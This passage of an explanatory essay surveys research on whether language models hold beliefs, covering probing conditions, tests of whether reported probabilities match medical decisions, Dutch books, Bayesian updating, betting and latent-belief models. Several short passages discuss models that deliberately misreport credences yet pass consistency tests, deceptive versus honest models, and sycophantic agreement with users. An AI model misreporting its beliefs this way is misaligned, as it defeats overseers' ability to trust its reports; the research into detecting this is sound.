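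Incoherence can also come from the probe rather than the model. Hofweber and colleagues add that even a model trained for truthfulness has first learned from contradictory text, so a contradiction in its answers could be a failure of rationality or an accurate reproduction of that text. To separate these explanations, they and other researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose contradictions they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, so incoherence in an ordinary chatbot may come from its training text rather than its reasoning.

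### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the representation and the way of decoding it to be the same across subjects. A probe that works for the locations of cities should also work for the sizes of numbers. If one end of a direction in activation space meant "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two decoding schemes.

Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement because it is meant to let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions the researchers cannot answer themselves. For example, a company might use a model to interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The company might want to know what the model really thinks of an applicant, and a probe that works only for cities would not help. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some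 sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

Many states that have nothing to do with belief are uniform. For example, a probe might decode whether a sentence contains the word "not" in the same way for sentences about cities, numbers and job applicants.

How well a model satisfies uniformity also depends on the researcher's tools. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that probes work better at later layers when sentences combine several claims. This makes sense if the model, like a person judging "A and B", has to assess each part before it can assess the whole. A probe fixed at one layer would then miss some beliefs, but a method that knew where to look for each kind of sentence would find them, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as uniform. So a model could fail the condition now and pass it later without any change to its weights. That is acceptable in a standard for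 what researchers can usefully measure, but it makes failure weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, since better tools don't change whether the model has them. A dispositionalist, who doesn't care how beliefs are stored, would have little reason to accept the condition.

### Use

Finally, the model should tend to use the state as a belief when computing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to stay dry in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those for a false statement, and the model now recommends the newspaper. The change suggests that the model had been using the original state as a belief about umbrellas.

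For grammar, it is simple to predict how changing a representation should change a model's output. If a researcher changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for such representations, which include carrying information about the grammatical property and affecting the model's output in the right way. The right change is usually harder to predict for a representation of truth, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from representing the truth accurately but would produce different outputs. Researchers have therefore tested whether models use these representations mostly on simple tasks, such as asking whether a statement is true.

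A state can affect a model's output without being a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to emotion-like states in language models and finds the best support for the use condition, since changing such a state systematically changes behaviour. The accuracy condition has no direct analogue for these states. A state that encodes the user's opinion would be harder to rule out as a belief. If a model tends to agree with its users, altering that state could change its answer from "true" to "false", just as altering a belief would. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a task where agreeing with the user does not help, such as writing a program that has to run.

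### Stability over time

All four conditions concern a single moment, but people's beliefs mostly last from one day to the next and change for a reason. In the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns E should make her new credence in A, P₁(A), equal to her old credence in A on the assumption that E is true, P₀(A | E).

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in language models must meet any requirement on how they change over time. Philosophers disagree more about rules for changing beliefs than about coherence at one time, and researchers have few methods for tracking a model's beliefs as they change. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to count changes during training against a model, but think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the Bayesian rule does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear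 what would count as evidence for a system that does not perceive anything. This argument is hard to defend for coding agents, which change their plans when a test fails.

The omission matters because the four conditions may not separate belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that accepted propositions also guide outputs, can concern any subject and are coherent to some degree. Many accepted propositions are also true, though they don't have to be, so an internal state could do well on all four conditions without being a belief. On their account, belief differs from acceptance because it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. To find out whether a model believes or only accepts that a ladder is stable, a researcher would have to vary both the evidence about the ladder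 and the height of the climb.

### A candidate that tracks expert opinion

Friedman and Duede also suggest that a probe for truth might instead detect whether experts widely believe a claim. A state that encoded this would help a model predict text, since much writing repeats what experts think. Such a state is a hard case for all four conditions.

A state that tracks expert opinion could even score higher on accuracy than one that tracks the truth. Suppose researchers use reference works to label 1,000 statements true or false, and the experts who wrote those works were wrong about ten of them. The state that tracks expert opinion would match all 1,000 labels, while the state that tracks the truth would match only 990.

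The coherence condition rules out one version of the candidate, a state that only registers whether experts believe a claim. Experts believe neither that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even nor that it is odd, so this state would give both claims 0, when the two values should add up to 1. But the state might instead encode the experts' average credence. This version passes however many open questions the researcher includes, because averaging coherent credences always gives coherent credences. For example, if two coherent experts have credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in a claim, their credences in its negation are 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.

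The candidate would pass a test of uniformity on geography, chemistry and law, because all three fields have experts. It would fail on facts that no expert has an opinion about, such as the location of a user's keys. If she mentions that they are in the blue bowl, the model can later tell her where they are. Few test sets contain statements of this kind.

There is some evidence that models represent truth and opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed used a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probe is therefore less likely to have been detecting what somebody once believed, but it could still have been detecting present-day expert opinion, which agrees with the truth far more often.

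To test the use condition, the researcher needs a case where the experts are wrong and the model has reason to know it. Suppose a coding agent reads in the official documentation that a function returns a list, then runs the function and gets a single number. If the agent then writes code that handles a number, it is not relying on the documentation. If the candidate state still marks "the function returns a list" as true, that state encodes what the experts wrote, and something else guides the agent's code.

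## Testing whether reported probabilities match decisions

Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it. Researchers can apply a similar standard to the probabilities a model reports, without looking inside the model. If it reports a 30% chance that a patient is ill, it should make the decisions of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance. But a sensible decision also depends on how bad it would be to miss the illness or to treat a healthy person. Nobody knows what preferences a language model has about these outcomes, if it has any.

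### Inferring beliefs from choices

Decision theorists faced the same problem with people. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to work out someone's beliefs and desires together from her choices. Suppose Ann prefers apples to pears. We offer her an apple if a coin lands heads and a pear if it lands tails, or the same bet with the fruits swapped. If she has no preference between the bets and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, her credence in heads must be 0.5. We can then use further bets on the coin to measure how much she values other things. Suppose we find that a plum is worth 6 to her on a scale where a pear is worth 0 and an apple 10. If she is equally happy with a plum and a bet that gives her an apple if it rains and a pear if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

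The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. He began with conditions on a person's preferences. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If two options have the same result in dry weather, her choice between them must depend only on their results in the rain. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions acts as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. Wilder suggests in *do llms have beliefs* that we can call the probabilities in the theorem the agent's beliefs.

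The theorem does not show that anything inside the agent computes probabilities, so it suits a dispositionalist or an interpretationist better than a representationalist. It also singles out one set of probabilities only if each prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. Someone who would rather win an ice cream if it is sunny than if it rains may think sunshine is more likely, or may enjoy ice cream more in the sun. Savage's conditions also cover preferences between every possible pair of options, which is far more than any experiment could collect from a language model.

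Asking people for a probability and paying them according to their Brier scores is quicker, but this method gives a language model no clear reason to answer honestly. If a model's main goal is to sound reassuring, for example, it may report a low probability of illness whatever scoring rule the prompt mentions. Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score. The probabilities reported by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Those reported by Llama 4 Scout typically changed by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation. A report that stays the same under both prompts is stable, but this doesn't show that the model was trying to score well.

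### A decision maker with unknown preferences

Yamin and colleagues therefore assume almost nothing about what the model values. They ask whether any nearly rational agent whose credences matched the probabilities the model reported could have made the same decisions.

Let x stand for what the agent knows about a patient, θ for her true state (ill or healthy) and a for an action, such as diagnosing her with the illness or clearing her. The agent has a credence P(θ | x) in each state and a utility u(a, θ) for each combination of action and state. The expected utility of an action is

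V(a, x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) · u(a, θ).

A strict maximiser always takes the action with the highest V. This is a lot to ask of a language model, which may decide differently when someone repeats the question. So Yamin and colleagues use a looser standard from economics, the perturbed utility maximiser. This agent takes each action a with some probability λ_a, and it sets these probabilities to maximise

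Σ_a λ_a · V(a, x) − C(λ).

The sum is the agent's expected utility. C(λ) is a penalty that depends only on the action probabilities. For instance, it may be lower when the agent varies its actions than when it always does the same thing. Yamin and colleagues require C to be strictly convex, which means that the penalty for a blend of two different sets of probabilities is lower than the average of their separate penalties. This ensures that only one set is best.

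Suppose that diagnosing a patient has utility 4 if she is ill and −2 if she is healthy, and that clearing her has utility 0 either way. At a credence of 0.3 that she is ill, diagnosing has an expected utility of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2, so an agent that always maximises expected utility would clear every such patient. If the cost function C(λ) is Σ_a λ_a log λ_a, the best action probabilities are the softmax of the expected utilities, the same function that turns a language model's scores into token probabilities. The agent then diagnoses 45% of patients at a credence of 0.3 and 73% at a credence of 0.5. Other cost functions describe agents whose preferences vary at random, or agents that are reluctant to depart from a default policy, much as developers penalise a model for departing from its pretrained version.

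The utility may depend on the action and the patient's true state, but not on the other details in x. Without this restriction, the theory would fit any behaviour. For example, if a model diagnosed exactly those patients whose records contain an even number of words, we could say that it prefers to diagnose exactly those patients. Every decision would then maximise its utility, whatever it believed about their health. Wilder argues more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise anything, so a description in terms of belief is useful only if it holds the agent to some standard.

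### Sufficiency

The decisions of a perturbed utility maximiser depend on a patient's record only through the agent's credence. Among patients for whom it has the same credence, whether it diagnoses a particular one is a matter of chance and has nothing to do with who is really ill. So once we know the credence, the decision tells us nothing more about the patient's state:

P(θ | credence, action) = P(θ | credence).

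This condition is sufficiency. To test it, a researcher puts the reported probability in place of the credence.

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. In a separate conversation about each patient, it makes these decisions:

| Decision | Patients | Ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Clear | 60 | 12 | 20% |
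| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, but sufficiency fails, because the patients the model diagnosed are more than twice as likely to be ill as those it cleared. The best prediction from the report alone is 0.3 for every patient, which gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Someone who also knows the decision can predict 0.45 for the diagnosed patients and 0.20 for the others, which lowers the error to 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.195, a fall of 7%. Some information about the patients therefore affected the decisions but not the reports.

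Yamin and colleagues say that a rational agent in this position must "know more than they say". This could happen without concealment if the model's credences ranged from 0.25 to 0.35 and it reported them all as 0.3, but its decisions followed the finer differences. Sufficiency can hold even when beliefs are false. A model could report 0.3 for a group in which 90% were ill and still pass, as long as its decisions did not separate the ill from the healthy. Loss aversion would not explain a failure, because Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency also holds for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities when they choose.

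The restriction on utility makes some failures hard to interpret. Suppose a model underestimates how much age raises the risk of heart disease, and also thinks that missing the disease is worse in an older patient. Among patients given the same reported probability, it will diagnose the older ones more often, and a larger share of the older ones will be ill. Sufficiency then fails even though the model reported its beliefs sincerely. Yamin and colleagues accept this consequence because a preference that happens to track illness can't be distinguished from a belief about illness by observation alone. They therefore count whatever helps to predict the patient's state as part of the belief.

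### Monotonicity

Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. A model that chose its reports and decisions at random would pass, because its decisions would carry no information about who was ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that decisions change in a sensible direction as the reported probability rises.

The general form of this requirement is cyclic monotonicity. Take several credences b₁, …, b_M, arranged in a circle. Write q(b) for the agent's action probabilities at credence b, and v(b) for the list of expected utilities of its actions. Then

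Σ_m q(b_m) · [v(b_m) − v(b_{m+1})] ≥ 0.

In words, the agent's total expected utility could not rise if it moved each set of action probabilities one place round the circle, using the set suited to one credence at the next. Moving the sets leaves the total cost C the same, so if total expected utility rose, the agent could have done better at one or more of the credences by using a different set. That is impossible, because it had already chosen the best set for each credence.

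The condition is simpler when there are only two states. For each action, let d_a = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy), which is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. As the credence in illness rises, the average of d_a, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, must never fall, and it must strictly rise whenever the action probabilities change.

Now suppose a model can only diagnose or clear, and behaves as follows:

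| Reported probability of illness | Share of patients diagnosed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 |

Let D be d for diagnosing minus d for clearing. Between reports of 0.2 and 0.5, the weighted average changes by 0.3 × D, so D cannot be negative. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it changes by −0.1 × D, so D cannot be positive. So D must be 0, which would mean the patient's health made no difference to which action was better. Yamin and colleagues exclude such utilities, and an agent with one would have had no reason to change its decisions. Therefore, no utility can reconcile these decisions with the reports.

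If the model could also defer to a colleague, the same diagnosis rates might be reasonable. Suppose it cleared 80%, 40% and 10% of patients at the three reported probabilities and deferred on 10%, 20% and 60%. If deferring is as good for ill patients as diagnosing them, the relevant figure is the share of patients the model did not clear, which rises from 20% to 60% to 90%. Yamin and colleagues therefore test all the actions together, using a computer program to search for a set of values d_a that would make the whole pattern consistent.

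### What the two conditions establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's reports and decisions satisfy both sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity if and only if some perturbed utility maximiser holds the reports as its credences and produces exactly the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. To show that the two conditions are enough, they construct such an agent. (For this direction of the proof, C may be convex without being strictly convex.) Monotonicity guarantees a cost function that makes the model's action probabilities optimal at each report. Sufficiency then guarantees that an agent that draws its actions from those probabilities will diagnose ill and healthy patients as often as the model did. So researchers who have only these data and assume nothing more about utility have no third condition to test.

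Yamin and colleagues compare a pass to a failed attempt to disprove the report. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, even with a strategy as simple as halving every credence before reporting it, so that 0.6 becomes 0.3. Patients given equal credences would still get equal reports, which preserves sufficiency, and higher credences would still get higher reports, which preserves monotonicity. Because the tests allow any utility, a model could even pass while reporting 0.9 when its credence was 0.1, and vice versa. Its decisions would match those of an agent that believed the reports and preferred to diagnose healthy people.

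Comparing the reports with the patients' true states would probably expose the reversed reports, since most patients with high numbers would be healthy. It would also show that the halved reports were too low, but a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would give the same numbers. Researchers need another kind of evidence to tell these two cases apart, and Yamin and colleagues regard studies of a model's activations as complementary to their own. Passing the test is also weak evidence if the model's decisions hardly vary, because a model that deferred on every patient would satisfy both conditions whatever it reported.

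### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four tasks used real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. For the other two, a pediatrician built statistical models of fever and infant crying, and the researchers drew cases from them. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The researchers asked the model for a probability in one conversation. In another, they asked whether it felt able to decide and which diagnosis it would give if it had to, then classified the answers as diagnosing, clearing or deferring.

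All 16 combinations of model and task failed the statistical test of sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a separate program to predict each patient's true state, first from the model's report and then from the report and the decision together. The table gives the average fall in squared error from adding the decision, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Fall in prediction error | Tasks with clear strict monotonicity |
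|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

The first three averages are a little smaller than the 7% for the invented patients above, and Llama's is about twice as large. Knowing the decision reduced the error by 16% on average for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the failures, which makes sense because recalibration changes what a report of 0.3 stands for but does not help identify which patients with that report are ill.

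Some of the failures may come from noise, since repeated reports about the same patient typically varied by about 0.1. If a report is too high or too low by chance, and the decision in the other conversation follows the model's usual credence, the decision will contain information that the report lacks. The model would then fail the test even though a credence guided its decisions and it was trying to report that credence.

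The results on monotonicity were better. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports into five groups from low to high and compared the decisions across them. The decisions showed clear strict monotonicity in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with weak monotonicity, under which the weighted average may stay level but not fall. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. Wilder, a coauthor, concludes that it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs for simple tasks like these. The evidence supports this better for GPT-5 with high reasoning than for Llama, whose reports left out much more information that its decisions contained.

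### Consistency with the axioms of probability

A model's reports can guide its decisions without being consistent with one another. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability that a patient has heart disease. It also reports a 0.5 probability that her heart trace is abnormal, and a probability of disease of 0.6 if the trace is abnormal and 0.2 if it is normal. Together, these last three numbers imply that the probability of disease is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, not 0.3. The model may still treat the patient just as an agent with a credence of 0.3 would.

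Yamin and colleagues ran this test on the same models and tasks. The models' reports were usually much less consistent than predictions from a program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best throughout. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so one kind of test cannot replace the other.

An old argument connects the probability axioms to decisions. If someone treats her credences as fair prices for bets, and those credences break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this argument to Ramsey. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite set of events are safe from Dutch books if and only if they are consistent with some probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) treats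 this result as the simplest case of a representation theorem and proposes using such theorems to test language models.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) checked whether the probabilities in language models' share price forecasts were consistent. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would be slightly negative, 0.3833 that it would be slightly positive, and 0.8167 that it would be one or the other. At prices matching these probabilities, a bookmaker could buy tickets paying $1 on each of the first two events for a total of 78.33 cents and sell a $1 ticket on the combined event for 81.67 cents. Whatever the share did, the payouts would cancel, leaving a certain profit of 3.34 cents.

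Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against each of 15 models. It ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' forecasts were about equally accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the profit against GPT-OSS-120B ten times larger. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measured the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs. Incoherent responses could come from incoherent beliefs or from a failure to report coherent ones.

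Some of the newest models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for probabilities that should fit together as in the heart patient example. The models had to judge, for example, whether a news source was careful from its record of past reports. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's contradictions mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted. In every model, the answers that contradicted others most were also further from the truth.

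Potash asked every question in a separate conversation, which makes the test harder to pass. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models mostly give coherent probabilities within one dialogue, but models often contradict themselves between dialogues. Within a dialogue, a model can adjust each answer to fit its earlier ones, so consistency there may only show that it can do the arithmetic. But disagreement between conversations need not be irrational if each conversation is with a separate instance of the model. *Revealed Rationality* recommends at least giving the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, in all the questions being compared.

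### Consistency when evidence arrives

Researchers have also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when they receive new evidence. Earlier models often broke it in obvious ways. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when it read a relevant passage, but fell to 0.71 when it read an irrelevant one, which should have made no difference. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update in a roughly Bayesian way, but less well as an interaction goes on.

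In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on later tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. They infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1 probability of illness and thinks a test result is 25 times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is really only 5 times as likely. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's figures gives 0.74, but the correct probability is 0.36. If the model answered 0.4, it would be inconsistent with its own figures but nearly right. So a model may break Bayes' rule because the numbers researchers put into the rule are less accurate than whatever the model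 used to answer.

### Bets

A bet is a simple way to compare a report with a decision, if the model understands the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair odds on their own answers. When the question was worded briefly, GPT-4o offered even odds 81% of the time, apparently because it misunderstood betting odds. Those offers are therefore little evidence of what the model believed.

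*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether seven models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, and all except Gemma 2 always picked the side with the better odds. The study then took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured each model's credence, either from the number it stated or from the token probabilities of its answer. Separately, the model was told the market's probability and asked to bet. A model with a credence of 0.35 in an event that the market puts at 0.25 should bet that the event will happen. To maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, it should stake (0.35 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 13.3% of its money. The size of the bet depends on attitude to risk, but any bettor who prefers more money to less should choose the same side.

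The models often bet against their own measured credences. None matched its credence more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Each model tended to choose the same sides when the researchers changed its instructions about risk, so something fairly stable other than the measured credence guided the bets.

One possible explanation is that the models learned from the market price, which they had not seen when they gave their credences. A sensible forecaster might move towards the market after learning that others disagreed. This could explain bets that were too small, but not bets on the wrong side, because a forecaster who moves from 0.35 part of the way towards 0.25 still thinks the event is underpriced. Random variation could push a credence across the market price when the two were close, but it would be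 unlikely to put a model on the wrong side more than half the time. The biased coin objection also applies to the credences that Pal and colleagues took from token probabilities, because a model asked for its best answer may put nearly all the probability on one reply.

Pal and colleagues also found that models with better-calibrated token-based credences tended to follow those credences less closely when betting. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only seven models, but it fits the example of the 100 patients, where perfectly calibrated reports left out information that affected the decisions.

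Pal and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer reasoning models may be more consistent. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that the stated beliefs of these newer models agreed well with the options they later chose, although the models overreacted to new data. Smolin and Wilder, who treat belief as a hidden quantity underlying many responses, told models how probable an event had to be before they should act. Weaker models applied this threshold inconsistently, and the probability at which they acted changed with the wording of the instruction. A mismatch between a reported probability and a decision may therefore mean that the model misapplied the rule for acting, even if the report was a good guide to its belief.

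## Testing whether one belief explains many answers and survives argument

When a model's reported probability and its decision disagree, those two responses alone cannot show which better reflects what the model believes. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, and they often treat each answer as an imperfect measurement of something they cannot observe, which statisticians call a latent variable. Smolin and Wilder apply this idea to language models. They ask a model many questions about the same case, infer one number z between 0 and 1 from some of its responses, and use z to predict the others. If the predictions are accurate, they consider it useful to call z the model's degree of belief.

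### From a hidden number to a choice

Suppose a model has to decide whether to recommend a test for kidney disease (a = 1) or not (a = 0). Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower. Each prompt has its own α and β, and β must be positive. The model is as likely to recommend the test as not when logit(z) = −α/β. That value of z is its decision threshold, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes around the threshold.

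With α = 1.386 and β = 2, the threshold is 1/3, because −α/β is −0.693, the logit of 1/3. At z = 0.5 the logit is 0, the right-hand side is 1.386, and the chance of recommending the test is 0.8. At z = 0.2 the right-hand side is 1.386 − 2 × 1.386 = −1.386, and the chance is 0.2. If β were 8 and the threshold were still 1/3, the two chances would be 0.996 and 0.004, so the threshold would act almost as a strict rule.

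A researcher who sees only the model's choices has to infer z from them. Suppose z is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, and the model recommends the test in response to two different prompts that both have α = 1.386 and β = 2. For each such prompt, the probability that the model recommends the test is 0.8 if z is 0.5 and 0.2 if z is 0.2. The probability that z is 0.5 is then 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. The probability that the model will recommend the test in response to a third such prompt is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. Smolin and Wilder do the same calculation over all values of z from 0 to 1.

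If the choice rule could take any form, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, the digits of z = 0.1011 could record a model's responses to four prompts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. That z would reproduce the responses but have nothing to do with kidney disease. A positive β prevents this, because a higher z must then make the test more likely whatever the prompt. With only two actions, this is what cyclic monotonicity requires. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the responses are independent once we know z, so z has to account for any dependence between them.

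To put z on a probability scale, they assume that the probabilities a model reports average to z. This makes a threshold of 1/3 comparable with an instruction to act at 33%, but it also carries any consistent bias in the reports into z. If a model always reported half its credence, z and the estimated thresholds would both be too low.

### Sixteen responses to each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases came from a US health survey, and the model decided whether to test each person for chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and decided whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it read about social science experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher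 average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 set a standard in one of three equivalent ways. For example, the model could be told to act if the probability of disease was at least one third, told that missing the disease was twice as bad as testing a healthy person, or offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if not. At a probability p, the bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. Other versions used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

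After fitting the formula on one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions in new cases from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses. Accuracy broadly rose with general capability, and the predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder then tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and replacing the formula with more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, which supports the idea of a single belief better than accuracy alone would.

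A belief should also guide unfamiliar decisions. To test this, Smolin and Wilder replaced logit(z) in the formula with logit(z) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold an instruction implies, and used the same α and β for all three kinds of instruction. This let them fit the formula on instructions with costs and stated thresholds and then predict decisions about bets, or fit it on patients and Werewolf players and then predict decisions about experiments. For the most capable models, predictions stayed highly accurate and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance even when both the kind of instruction and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

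For the best models, one reported probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together, measured as improvement over guessing. Guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly, so if the other responses together ordered 90% correctly and the single report ordered 86%, the report would achieve 0.36 / 0.40 = 90% of their performance. Relying on one reported number is therefore somewhat justified for a strong model, but much less so for a weak one.

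Weaker models became more willing to act as z rose under each kind of instruction, but they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent stated threshold. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder infer that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, though these are not necessarily probabilities. They add that the caution about bets could simply be risk aversion.

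Something other than a belief about kidney disease could produce a consistent z. All 16 prompts gave the same patient profile, so a model that always relied on a rating of how unhealthy the patient sounded would also look coherent. A dispositionalist might reply that such a rating is a belief about the disease if it guides reports, bets and tests in the right way. A representationalist would want to see what the model was computing. The prompts also told the model to reason in writing before answering, so a strong model may have worked out a similar probability each time without having stored one. If a model pretended throughout that its patients were healthy, z would reflect that pretence.

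Smolin and Wilder also checked whether z is sufficient. For capable models, the decisions add little information about who is really ill once z is known. This looks better than the results of Yamin and colleagues, whose models all failed the test, but z has an advantage over a single report because Smolin and Wilder infer it partly from the decisions.

### The weights, the instance or the persona

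The 16 prompts about a patient went to separate conversations, so if one number fits all the responses, it would seem to be a property of the weights those conversations share. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, without asking for a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. About half of the variance among answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

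The share would be one half if the average answer varied between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the answers after each piece varied around their average by the same amount. Both variances would be 0.01, and 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. The share would be the same if both standard deviations were 0.01, so it does not measure how far apart the beliefs were.

In a second experiment, responses that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict responses that followed another, but responses that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors. Instances of one model therefore start with similar beliefs, and each instance's reasoning then shifts its responses. It is less clear how much of this shift is a change of belief and how much is the model repeating a conclusion it has already written.

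Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask more generally which of the things associated with a language model, if any, could be a mind with beliefs. The model as a whole is an unpromising candidate because it behaves differently in different contexts. Hardware is also unpromising, since one conversation may run partly in New York and partly in Texas, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. They prefer the "virtual instance" among the candidates philosophers had already proposed. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. This is close to what Smolin and Wilder mean by an instance.

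The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind lasts through a conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes his view as a kind of illusionism, on which the character a user seems to talk to is a projection of the user's own mind. Birch argues that little connects one step of the computation to the next except the transcript and the shared weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more information between steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of this information looks like a plan. In one rhyming couplet, for example, researchers found that Claude represented the second line's last word, "rabbit", before it began writing the line.

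However, a provider's software can discard these activations and recompute almost exactly the same ones from the transcript, and it often does when a conversation moves to another server. The activations are more detailed than the transcript, but the weights and the transcript together determine them. A researcher studying belief can therefore recreate an instance and question it again. If the provider switched to a different model halfway through the couplet, the new model might plan for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would say that a second mind had probably taken over, whereas Chalmers would treat the whole conversation as one continuing entity.

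A persona is a third possible believer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story. Beckmann and Butlin count a character as a persona only if it has a stable profile that researchers can recognise when it reappears.

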